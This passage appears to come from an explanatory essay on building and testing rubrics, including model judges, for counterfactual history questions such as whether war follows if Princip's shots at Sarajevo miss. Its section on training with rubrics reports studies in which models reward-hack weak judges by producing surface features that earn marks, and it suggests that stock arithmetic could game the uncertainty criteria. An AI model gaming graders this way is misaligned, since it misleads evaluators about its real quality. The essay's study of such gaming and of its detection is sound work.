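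Adding up points lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is reasonable for small faults but not for fatal ones. An answer that scores 2 on five truthfulness criteria and 0 on factual accuracy gets 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent, even though its conclusion depends on a falsehood. Failing any answer with a 0 would prevent this, but it would treat an answer with one fatal fault the same as an answer with four.

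A cap is less blunt. In this rubric, a 0 for fidelity, factual accuracy, fit or support limits the truthfulness total to 6 out of 12. An answer with four such faults can't score more than 4, so it still ranks below an answer with one. The cap doesn't apply to needless rewrites or missing steps, which weaken an argument without making it false. A program should apply the cap after the grader enters the scores, whereas WhatIfBench leaves this to the model judge.

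The evaluator should report the totals for truthfulness and uncertainty separately, because answers with the same sum can need different corrections. An answer with 10 points for truthfulness and none for uncertainty should express doubt, while one with 6 and 4 requires more accurate history.

### The historians' dispute

For the Sarajevo question, the fact sheet has to cover both sides of a long dispute. Schroeder (2025) notes in *Prudence vs Recklessness* that historians largely agree about how the war started and who started it, but still argue about what lay behind those decisions. A grader can check answers against the facts historians agree on.

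Lebow and Schroeder give opposing accounts of the outbreak of war in 1914 in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005). Lebow compares the war to a house fire that needed an unattended candle, a draughty window and a smoke alarm with a dead battery. His three conditions for the war were Germany's fear that it would soon be unable to win a war on two fronts, the threats to Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, and Russia's resolve not to back down as it had in 1909. Lebow thinks they coincided for only about two years.

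Even then, he argues, war needed a trigger, and the murder was an unusually effective one. It had six effects, all of which he considers probably necessary:

- It challenged Austria-Hungary in a way its leaders felt they had to answer with force.
- It outraged both emperors, Franz Joseph and Germany's Wilhelm II.
- It removed the main opponent of war in Vienna, who was the archduke himself.
- It may have persuaded Bethmann-Hollweg, the German chancellor, to risk war.
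- It helped him win over the Social Democrats, whose support he thought essential.
- It let German leaders move towards war in small steps while blaming others.

Franz Ferdinand believed that a war with Russia would bring down the Romanovs, the Habsburgs or both. Lebow cites the historian Samuel Williamson's suggestion that Vienna would have reacted differently if the victim had been Oskar Potiorek, the pro-war governor of Bosnia.

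Schroeder accepts that chance played a large part in the events of 1914 but still calls the war unavoidable. He compares the situation to an old car with bad brakes on a steep mountain road. A crash is not certain at the start, but it becomes certain at some point if the driver takes none of the steps needed to prevent it. Three powers were prepared to risk a general war. Russia would not accept another humiliation in the Balkans or let a rival control the Turkish Straits. Germany would not let its army become hopelessly inferior, and Austria-Hungary would not put up with further challenges from Serbia.

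These three powers had avoided war with one another for most of the previous 150 years, largely through diplomacy. Schroeder argues that by 1914 their leaders could no longer imagine taking the necessary steps, such as a joint effort to shore up Austria-Hungary's position. On his view, two missed shots would have left this unchanged and altered only the occasion, timing and form of the war.

Schroeder's own evidence raises a difficulty. Early in 1914, Russia objected to a German general's command in Constantinople, and diplomats found a face-saving way for Germany to back down. The old methods still worked when governments tried them, so perhaps governments would have tried them again in the next Balkan crisis.

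Other writers fall between the two or lean towards Schroeder. In the same volume, William Thompson combines four measures of strain in Europe, including clashes between rival states and the division into two alliances. His index rises from 0.28 in 1815–19 to 0.67 in 1910–13. But he concludes only that another spark "might have (not would have)" led to the same war. Times Higher Education's review of Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* argues that chance decides individual fates far more than it decided Europe's rush into war.

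Neither Lebow nor Schroeder answers the exact question, which has a deadline of 31 December 1916. Schroeder sets no date by which war had to come. Lebow's argument about Germany's war plan mostly concerns 1917 onward. An answer that relies on it still has to address Levy's objection that Germany would have attacked sooner.

A historian writing for the American Historical Association (2015) remembers a professor who dismissed the question by saying the war would have come anyway, "sooner or later". A grader can't test that claim, because no length of peace would count against it.

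The fact sheet should also mention that another conspirator threw a bomb at the archduke's car earlier that morning, wounding two officers in the car behind. The antecedent doesn't change the bombing, so Vienna would still have had a serious attack to protest.

### Grading two answers

The question is: "Suppose that on 28 June 1914 both of Princip's shots had missed and the police had arrested him on the spot. Would a war that included Germany, Russia and France have begun by 31 December 1916?" Both answers below are invented.

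The "fluent yes" reads:

"War was coming, whatever happened in Sarajevo. Russia's army programme was due to finish in 1917, and Germany's chief of staff had repeatedly urged war before it was too late. The Balkans had already had crises in 1908, 1912 and 1913, so the next was never far away. Austria-Hungary would have responded to it by invading Serbia. Russia, still bitter about 1909, would have mobilised, and Germany would have answered by attacking Russia's ally, France. The war might have started a summer or more later, but a general war by the end of 1916 was certain."

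The "careful no" reads:

"There would probably be no general war. I put the chance of one at 24 per cent. Austria-Hungary has an attack to protest about, but its heir, the archduke, is alive, and he opposed war with Serbia because he thought it would bring in Russia. Austria-Hungary also considered attacking Serbia three times in 1913 and held back each time. I think another serious crisis by the end of 1916 is 80 per cent likely. The four serious crises between 1905 and 1913 ended without a general war, so I give a new one a 30 per cent chance of causing one. Multiplying the two gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. I may be underrating Germany's fear of Russia's growing army. If that fear would have led Germany to force a war, my estimate rises to about 60 per cent."

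| Criterion | Fluent yes | Careful no | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the premise | 2 | 2 | Neither relies on the murder |
| Size of the rewrite | 2 | 2 | Neither adds a change |
| Factual accuracy | 2 | 1 | The careful no gets a date wrong: one of the three occasions was in December 1912 |
| Fit between assumptions | 2 | 2 | No conflict found |
| Support | 0 | 2 | The fluent yes turns a tendency into a certainty; the careful no starts from earlier crises |
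| Completeness | 2 | 1 | The fluent yes states each country's move; the careful no omits how a crisis would spread |
| **Truthfulness before the cap** | **10** | **10** | |
| **Truthfulness after the cap** | **6** | **10** | The 0 for support triggers the cap |
| Probabilities | 0 | 2 | One claims certainty; the other gives a number and shows the arithmetic |
| Rival outcomes | 0 | 2 | Only the careful no considers one |
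| **Uncertainty** | **0** | **4** | |
| **Sum** | **6** | **14** | |

The fluent yes has better facts and a more complete chain of events, but its evidence doesn't justify certainty. The chain has four steps: a new crisis, an Austrian attack, Russian mobilisation and a German attack on France. Even if each step had a 95 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only about an 81 per cent chance (0.95⁴). Germany's chief of staff had urged war in earlier crises, and the government had refused him.

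The careful no gives a probability of 24 per cent overall, and 60 per cent if Germany's fear would have led it to force a war. Those figures are coherent only if the probability that fear would have led Germany to force a war is at most 0.24 / 0.60, or 40 per cent. The answer describes this as a possibility it "may be underrating", which is consistent with that limit.

The rubric penalises the fluent "yes" answer for overconfidence three times, through the support score, the cap and the probability score. An evaluator who finds this too harsh can raise the cap. I would leave the cap as it is, because overclaiming makes an answer less truthful even when its individual facts are good.

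### How the weights change the ranking

So far every criterion has counted equally. A history teacher might multiply the scores for accurate facts and a complete account because they care more about those two criteria. The table shows how this changes the combined score, with and without the cap. The cap is always half the maximum for truthfulness.

| Weight on facts and completeness | Fluent yes, no cap | Fluent yes, with cap | Careful no |
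|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 10/16 = 63% | 6/16 = 38% | 14/16 = 88% |
| 3 | 18/24 = 75% | 10/24 = 42% | 18/24 = 75% |
| 4 | 22/28 = 79% | 12/28 = 43% | 20/28 = 71% |

Without the cap, the answers tie at a weight of 3, and the fluent yes scores higher at any weight above 3. At a weight of 4, for example, it gets 2 + 2 + 8 + 2 + 0 + 8 = 22 points for truthfulness and none for uncertainty. The careful no gets 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 16 for truthfulness and 4 for uncertainty, a total of 20.

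The cap reverses that result by limiting the fluent yes answer to 12 points. A milder cap of 80 per cent, the level WhatIfBench uses for overconfidence, would allow it 19.2 points. The careful no answer would still score slightly higher.

An evaluator who chose the weights after reading the answers could therefore pick the winner. The evaluator should fix the weights and caps in advance and publish the ranking under at least one other reasonable weighting. Equal weights are a sensible default when there is no particular reason to favour one criterion. If people will use the answers to make decisions, the two uncertainty criteria probably deserve more weight, since decision-makers need to know how far to trust an answer.

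### A careful answer with the opposite conclusion

The fluent yes lost because of how it argued, not because it predicted war. A third invented answer, the "careful yes", reaches a similar conclusion with better support:

"A general war would probably still have broken out, and I put the chance at 60 per cent. Germany would still have feared Russia's growing army if both shots had missed, and Austria-Hungary's leaders were already unwilling to accept more challenges from Serbia. I think another serious crisis by the end of 1916 was 85 per cent likely. The four serious crises between 1905 and 1913 ended without a general war. But Germany had restrained Austria-Hungary in the most recent ones, and by 1914 it feared losing its ally, so it would probably have backed an Austrian attack on Serbia. Russia had resolved not to back down again, so it would have mobilised. Germany would then have declared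 war, and France would have joined Russia to save their alliance. I therefore give a new crisis a 70 per cent chance of causing a general war, and 0.85 × 0.7 is about 0.6. If the archduke would have kept Vienna cautious, I would lower my estimate to about 30 per cent."

This answer gets 2 points on every criterion except support, where it gets 1. It compares the case with earlier crises and explains what had changed, but its estimate of 70 per cent is far above the base rate of 17 per cent per crisis. Raising the probability that much requires evidence almost 12 times as likely before a crisis that ends in general war as before one that doesn't. The answer gives good reasons, but it doesn't show that they are that strong.

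The careful yes therefore scores 15, with 11 for truthfulness and 4 for uncertainty, and the careful no scores 14. The one-point difference means little, since a grader who excused the wrong date would give both answers 15. One answer broadly follows Schroeder and the other Lebow, and at least one must be badly wrong about how likely war was. Both still deserve high marks because each gives true facts, shows its reasoning and states what would change its estimate.

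The rubric is not completely neutral between the two historians. An answer that followed Schroeder in calling the war unavoidable would get 0 for probabilities if it put the figure at 100 per cent, even if it set out his whole argument. The same answer could avoid the 0 by saying 95 per cent. The rubric also gives points for taking rival outcomes seriously, which comes more naturally to someone who thinks history could easily have gone differently. Evaluators can use the reversed-conclusion test to check for any remaining bias.

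### Adapting the rubric

Far-future and philosophical questions need a modified rubric. "Keep" in the table means that the criterion carries over unchanged.

| Criterion | Far-future question | Philosophical question |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the premise | Keep, including any date or condition | Restate: accept what the thought experiment stipulates |
| Size of the rewrite | Restate: make the fewest departures from present knowledge | Drop |
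| Factual accuracy | Keep, for claims about the past and present | Restate: describe theories and arguments correctly |
| Fit between assumptions | Keep | Keep |
| Support | Restate: explain why a pattern should last that long | Restate: test the principle on other cases; drop base rates |
| Completeness | Keep | Restate: give the steps of the argument instead of causes |
| Probabilities | Keep | Keep, but accept answers that depend on a stated theory |
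| Rival outcomes | Restate: also say what early signs would favour each outcome | Restate: answer the strongest opposing view |

### A far-future question

The question of whether more people will live off the Earth than on it in the year 2500 changes nothing in the past, so there are no historical facts for the minimal-rewrite rule to protect. Instead, the grader lists every assumption in the answer that isn't yet known to be possible. An answer gets 0 if it needlessly assumes something that breaks a known law of nature, such as faster-than-light travel, 1 if it assumes a smaller discovery it doesn't need, and 2 if it makes no needless assumptions of this kind.

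Support is harder to provide for this question than for the one about 1914. People first went into space in 1961, so the record of human spaceflight covers about 65 years, while the question is about a time 474 years away. An answer that only extends a trend from that record should score no more than 1 for support.

The early signs come from Lebow's idea of conditional forecasts, which he recommends because chance makes single predictions unreliable. Researchers write several scenarios, say in advance which events would fit each one, and revise the scenarios as events unfold. This lets a grader check part of a 474-year forecast much sooner.

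Here is another invented answer:

"I put the chance at about 3 per cent. Nobody yet lives permanently off the Earth, and space stations depend on supplies from it. I give a 30 per cent chance that a self-sufficient settlement exists by 2300. If one does, I give a 20 per cent chance that such settlements hold a billion people by 2400. If they do, I give a 50 per cent chance that they outnumber the people on Earth in 2500. A settlement that could make all its own spare parts by 2100 would double my estimate."

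The arithmetic is right, since 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03. The answer gets 2 each for fidelity, departures from present knowledge, factual accuracy, fit and completeness. It gets 1 for support because it gives no comparable case for such rapid growth, so its truthfulness total is 11 out of 12. It gets 2 for probabilities. It gets 1 for rival outcomes because it names an early sign but ignores a serious rival route to the same result, a collapse in the Earth's own population. Its uncertainty total is 3 out of 4.

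### A philosophical question

Another question is whether a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small population of very happy people. The criterion about the size of the rewrite doesn't apply here, because the case doesn't claim to be realistic. Lebow likewise exempts "miracle" counterfactuals from most of his criteria, since their value lies in making people think about issues they would otherwise miss.

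Fidelity to the question still matters. If an answer objects that so many people would run out of food and be miserable, it changes the question, whose premise is that their lives are worth living.

An invented answer might read:

"If only total wellbeing matters, the larger population can be better. A hundred billion people with 1 unit of wellbeing each have 100 billion units, while a billion people with 80 each have 80 billion. If average wellbeing matters, the smaller population is better, because its average is 80 rather than 1. Both views have drawbacks. The total view implies that halving everyone's wellbeing would be an improvement if it more than doubled the population, and the average view implies that adding a person with a good life makes things worse if everyone else's life is better. I am 35 per cent confident that the larger population is better."

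The answer describes both theories correctly and tests each on another case, so it gets 2 each for fidelity, accuracy, fit and support. It gets 1 for completeness because it never explains why the problems with the total view outweigh those with the average view. With one criterion dropped, the truthfulness maximum is 10 and the cap is 5. The answer scores 9 out of 10.

For uncertainty, the answer gets 1 for probabilities, because it doesn't explain its 35 per cent figure, and 2 for its treatment of rival views. An answer with no overall figure could still get full marks for probabilities if it made clear what follows from each theory, since some philosophers doubt that such questions have a single correct answer. To assess more closely how well an answer handles an objection, the evaluator could use LMCA's ratings of strength and centrality.

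An evaluator should not average scores across the three kinds of question. The philosophical answer scored 9 out of 10 and the far-future answer scored 11 out of 12. These are close as percentages, but the philosophical answer didn't have to match any record of real events.

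## Testing the rubric and the judge

The careful yes scored 15 out of 16 and the careful no scored 14. Those marks mean little until the evaluator knows whether another grader would give similar marks and whether worse answers would get lower ones. The evaluator can test both before grading any answers that matter.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers pass or fail on factual accuracy:

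| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A passes** | 80 | 8 |
| **Grader A fails** | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 answers, which sounds good. But A passes 88 answers and B passes 87, so they would often agree even if they handed out marks at random. At those rates they would agree on 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13, or 78.1 per cent. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

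Here it is (0.850 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The low figure is fair, because the graders agree on only 5 of the 20 answers that at least one grader failed.

For a criterion scored 0, 1 or 2, weighted kappa treats a 0 against a 2 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2. The evaluator should calculate it separately for each criterion, because graders may agree closely about facts but hardly at all about support.

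Kappa measures how much the graders agree, so it can't show whether they are right. For example, the careful "no" answer gave the wrong date for one of the occasions when Austria-Hungary considered attacking Serbia. If neither grader knows the correct date, both will give the answer full marks for accuracy.

Model judges often agree in this way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared them with human markers on nine sets of work. On all seven sets that used graded levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human markers. For essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and humans. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, because the judges read the researchers' version of each rubric, while the human markers had the original guidance.

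The judges also made the same confident mistakes. One judge, Jev, is a decision model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. An evaluator therefore needs experts to mark a sample of the answers, however closely the model judges agree.

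### Planting faults

Another test is to damage a good answer on purpose. The evaluator takes the careful yes, for example, and makes three copies with one fault each:

- A false fact: "Russia had cancelled its army programme in 1913."
- A conflicting assumption: "Powers that are losing ground avoid risks", in an answer that needs Germany to take one.
- An unsupported certainty: Germany "was bound to back" an Austrian attack, where the original said "would probably have backed".

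A fourth copy has a harmless wording change. The judge grades each copy in a new session, and the evaluator checks whether the mark for the relevant criterion is lower than the original's. A lower mark for completeness doesn't count as catching a false fact.

The detection rate is the share of damaged copies on which the right mark falls. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless copies on which the same mark falls. Here are invented results for 40 good answers:

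| Planted fault | Mark that should fall | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Factual accuracy | 32 of 40 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Conflicting assumption | Fit | 14 of 40 (35%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Unsupported certainty | Support | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

This judge seems better at catching unsupported certainty than conflicting assumptions, most of which it misses. But it often lowers the mark for support when nothing is wrong. If one real answer in five had each fault, only 33 per cent of lowered marks for support would be justified (0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3)), compared with 64 per cent of lowered marks for fit.

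Forty answers give only rough rates. The 95 per cent range for 32 out of 40 runs from about 65 to 90 per cent.

### What judges miss

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) planted seven errors, one at a time, in a project that seven models had given an average mark of 95 per cent. Replacing the main finding with a wrong one lowered the average only to 92 per cent. Claiming a causal effect that the analysis could not show lowered it to 93 per cent.

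Those falls are smaller than the noise, since the same grader's marks for the same work differed by almost 4 points on average. The rubric had 26 criteria, so a judge that gave no credit for one of them would usually lower the total by only about 4 per cent. This is a good reason to check the score for the individual criterion rather than the total.

One planted error did change the total. The project presented made-up data as downloaded, and the rubric gives such work zero overall. Six of the seven graders applied that rule. The other, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave all eight copies 100 per cent. A cap or an automatic zero makes a serious fault show in the total only if the judge notices it.

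Some faults are much harder to notice than others. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges to choose between a sound answer and one with a planted fault, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On the full test, most judges were right more than 90 per cent of the time for most faults. The figures in the table are lower because it covers harder pairs, each of which at least one judge had got wrong.

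| Judge | False fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omitted qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 87% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 66% | 96% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 91% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 53% | 63% | 64% |

Sonnet was the best judge overall but worse than GPT-4o at noticing omissions, so an evaluator who cares about missing qualifications can't choose a judge by its overall accuracy. Judges also miss conceptual errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, four judges caught at most about a third of 60 planted statements that misdescribed a rule or formula, though they raised no false alarms.

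Planted faults are also easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that holds back doubtful answers to database questions. Its model-based checks held back 70 to 90 per cent of answers with planted errors, but the whole system held back only 43.7 per cent of the wrong answers the model produced by itself. It also held back more than a third of the unchanged controls, so the rates for planted errors would have looked too good without those controls.

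### Order, length and style

Model judges used to favour an answer because of its position. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested for this by swapping two answers and counting how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the number that changed when the judge received the identical prompt twice, because verdicts can change without a swap. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, changed about 9 per cent of its verdicts this way on a set of ordinary user questions. After this subtraction, swapping changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones.

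GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five newer models penalised them, even when the padded answer was better. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent, and tone biased the newer language models as well. The rewriting may have made those answers less clear, which would justify part of the fall.

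In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two people chose it 57 per cent of the time on average.

These experiments compared two answers side by side. A rubric judge usually grades one answer at a time, which Lukassen and colleagues did not test. An evaluator can check whether formatting or tone changes the judge's marks by adding two more harmless copies to the planted-fault test, one with bullet points and one in an angrier tone. If the marks change, the evaluator can easily remove formatting before grading, but removing the tone means rewriting the answer.

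### Marking their own work

In Alexander's experiment, models marked their own final projects about 9 points higher than other models did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports this bias even when a program could verify the criteria, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias on the verifiable criteria but did not remove it.

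Some apparent self-preference has causes other than bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. A judge that can't solve a problem may also accept a wrong solution regardless of who wrote it. When Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, only 51 per cent of the examples in earlier research remained statistically significant.

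The Sarajevo question has no answer key that could separate these explanations, so it is safest to use a judge from a different developer. That removes direct self-preference but not shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They recommend using questions with known answers to measure each judge's error separately for each model it grades.

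### How well judges apply expert rubrics

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, about 13 per cent of them historical analysis and 11 per cent hypothetical or philosophical. One person drafted each task and its criteria, another reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made final changes. Nine people then marked 303 AI-written reports, and the researchers compared their marks with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

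They measured agreement with macro F1. For each possible verdict, F1 combines how often the human markers agree when the judge gives that verdict with how often the judge agrees when the markers give it. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across the possible verdicts, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Version of the rubric | Satisfied or not | Satisfied, partly or not |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people, with examples | 0.72–0.76 | 0.53–0.57 |
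| Written by people, without examples | 0.70–0.73 | 0.52–0.54 |
| Expanded by a language model | 0.51–0.56 | 0.37–0.42 |

The first row covers all three judges, and the other two cover the rubric experiments. Short examples raised agreement slightly, while having a model expand the criteria lowered it greatly. Agreement was also much lower when the rubric had a middle level. Some of this drop occurs because random marking agrees less often with three levels than with two, but the result still favours splitting each level of a rubric into yes-or-no questions.

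A judge can rank work sensibly and still give the wrong marks. Alexander also had the seven models grade 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants', at 0.74, but were 41 points lower on average. An evaluator could use such a judge to compare models, but would have to correct its marks against human ones before using it to decide whether an answer deserves 10 out of 12.

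### When a model trains on the rubric

Developers also use rubrics in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model writes an answer, a judge marks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This allows training on questions without an answer key, but the model may learn to produce surface features that earn marks instead of the quality the marks are supposed to indicate.

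In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. The training judge was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models not used in training checked the results.

With the stronger judge, the medical model's score on HealthBench was still rising at the end of training. With the weak judge, it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward kept rising. The researchers also measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three checkers rejected. In medicine, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent under the weak judge and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent under the stronger one.

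The wrongly credited answers fell into three groups of similar size. Some met only part of a multi-part criterion, some left the required point unstated, and others were merely on the right topic. An evaluator can reduce the first kind of error by giving each part its own line in the rubric.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The three checkers preferred the medical model trained with that judge to the untrained original on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

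The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 per cent depended on correct facts or the absence of a fault. The evidence for this is correlational, because the researchers did not train another model on a more balanced rubric.

The eight-criterion rubric for counterfactuals is better balanced, since half of its 16 points are for avoiding premise drift, needless changes, false facts and conflicts. Its two uncertainty criteria are easier to game, because a model trained on them could learn to end every answer with a multiplication and a stock rival theory, whether or not these influenced the estimate.

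Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same criteria twice. A stronger judge from another family regrades the answers every 20 steps to reveal any growing gap.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.
- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases on purpose, which lets them test whether a monitoring agent can tell from the training logs when gaming begins.
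- Mahmoud and colleagues measure how closely the model's answers without the rubric in its prompt resemble those it gives with the rubric there. In every run, the resemblance was greatest within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' scores were highest, so it could tell developers when to stop without the cost of a panel.

None of these removes the need to grade some answers without the rubric. If graders who haven't seen the criteria prefer the untrained model's answers, the trained model's higher rubric score does not mean its answers are better.

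### What to publish with a score

An evaluator should publish the full rubric, with its weights and caps, and the judge's exact version, prompt and settings. Other people can then criticise the rubric, but developers can also train on it. A reasonable compromise is to publish every criterion and keep some questions and their fact sheets private.

The evaluator should also report a 95 per cent range for the mean score. Suppose three judges grade 100 answers for truthfulness, and the evaluator averages the three marks for each answer. If those averages have a mean of 8.4 out of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2 / √100 = 0.2, and the range is about 8.0 to 8.8.

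Treating the 300 marks as independent would give a range of about 8.2 to 8.6, which is too narrow because judges make the same mistakes on the same answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that in up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, one set of answers was significantly better only if they counted every judge's vote as separate evidence.

With invented figures, a published result might read:

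"The answers scored 8.4 out of 12 for truthfulness (95 per cent range 8.0 to 8.8, 100 questions, three judges). Two historians also graded 30 of the answers. Weighted kappa was 0.62 between the two historians and 0.48 between the judges' average and the historians' average. The judges' marks were on average 0.9 points lower than the historians'. The judges caught 80 per cent of planted false facts (with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent), 35 per cent of conflicting assumptions (5 per cent) and 60 per cent of unsupported certainties (30 per cent)."

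The range of 8.0 to 8.8 reflects only the choice of questions. If the historians' marks are a better guide, the true average is nearer 9.3, which is outside that range, so readers also need to know about the 0.9-point gap.
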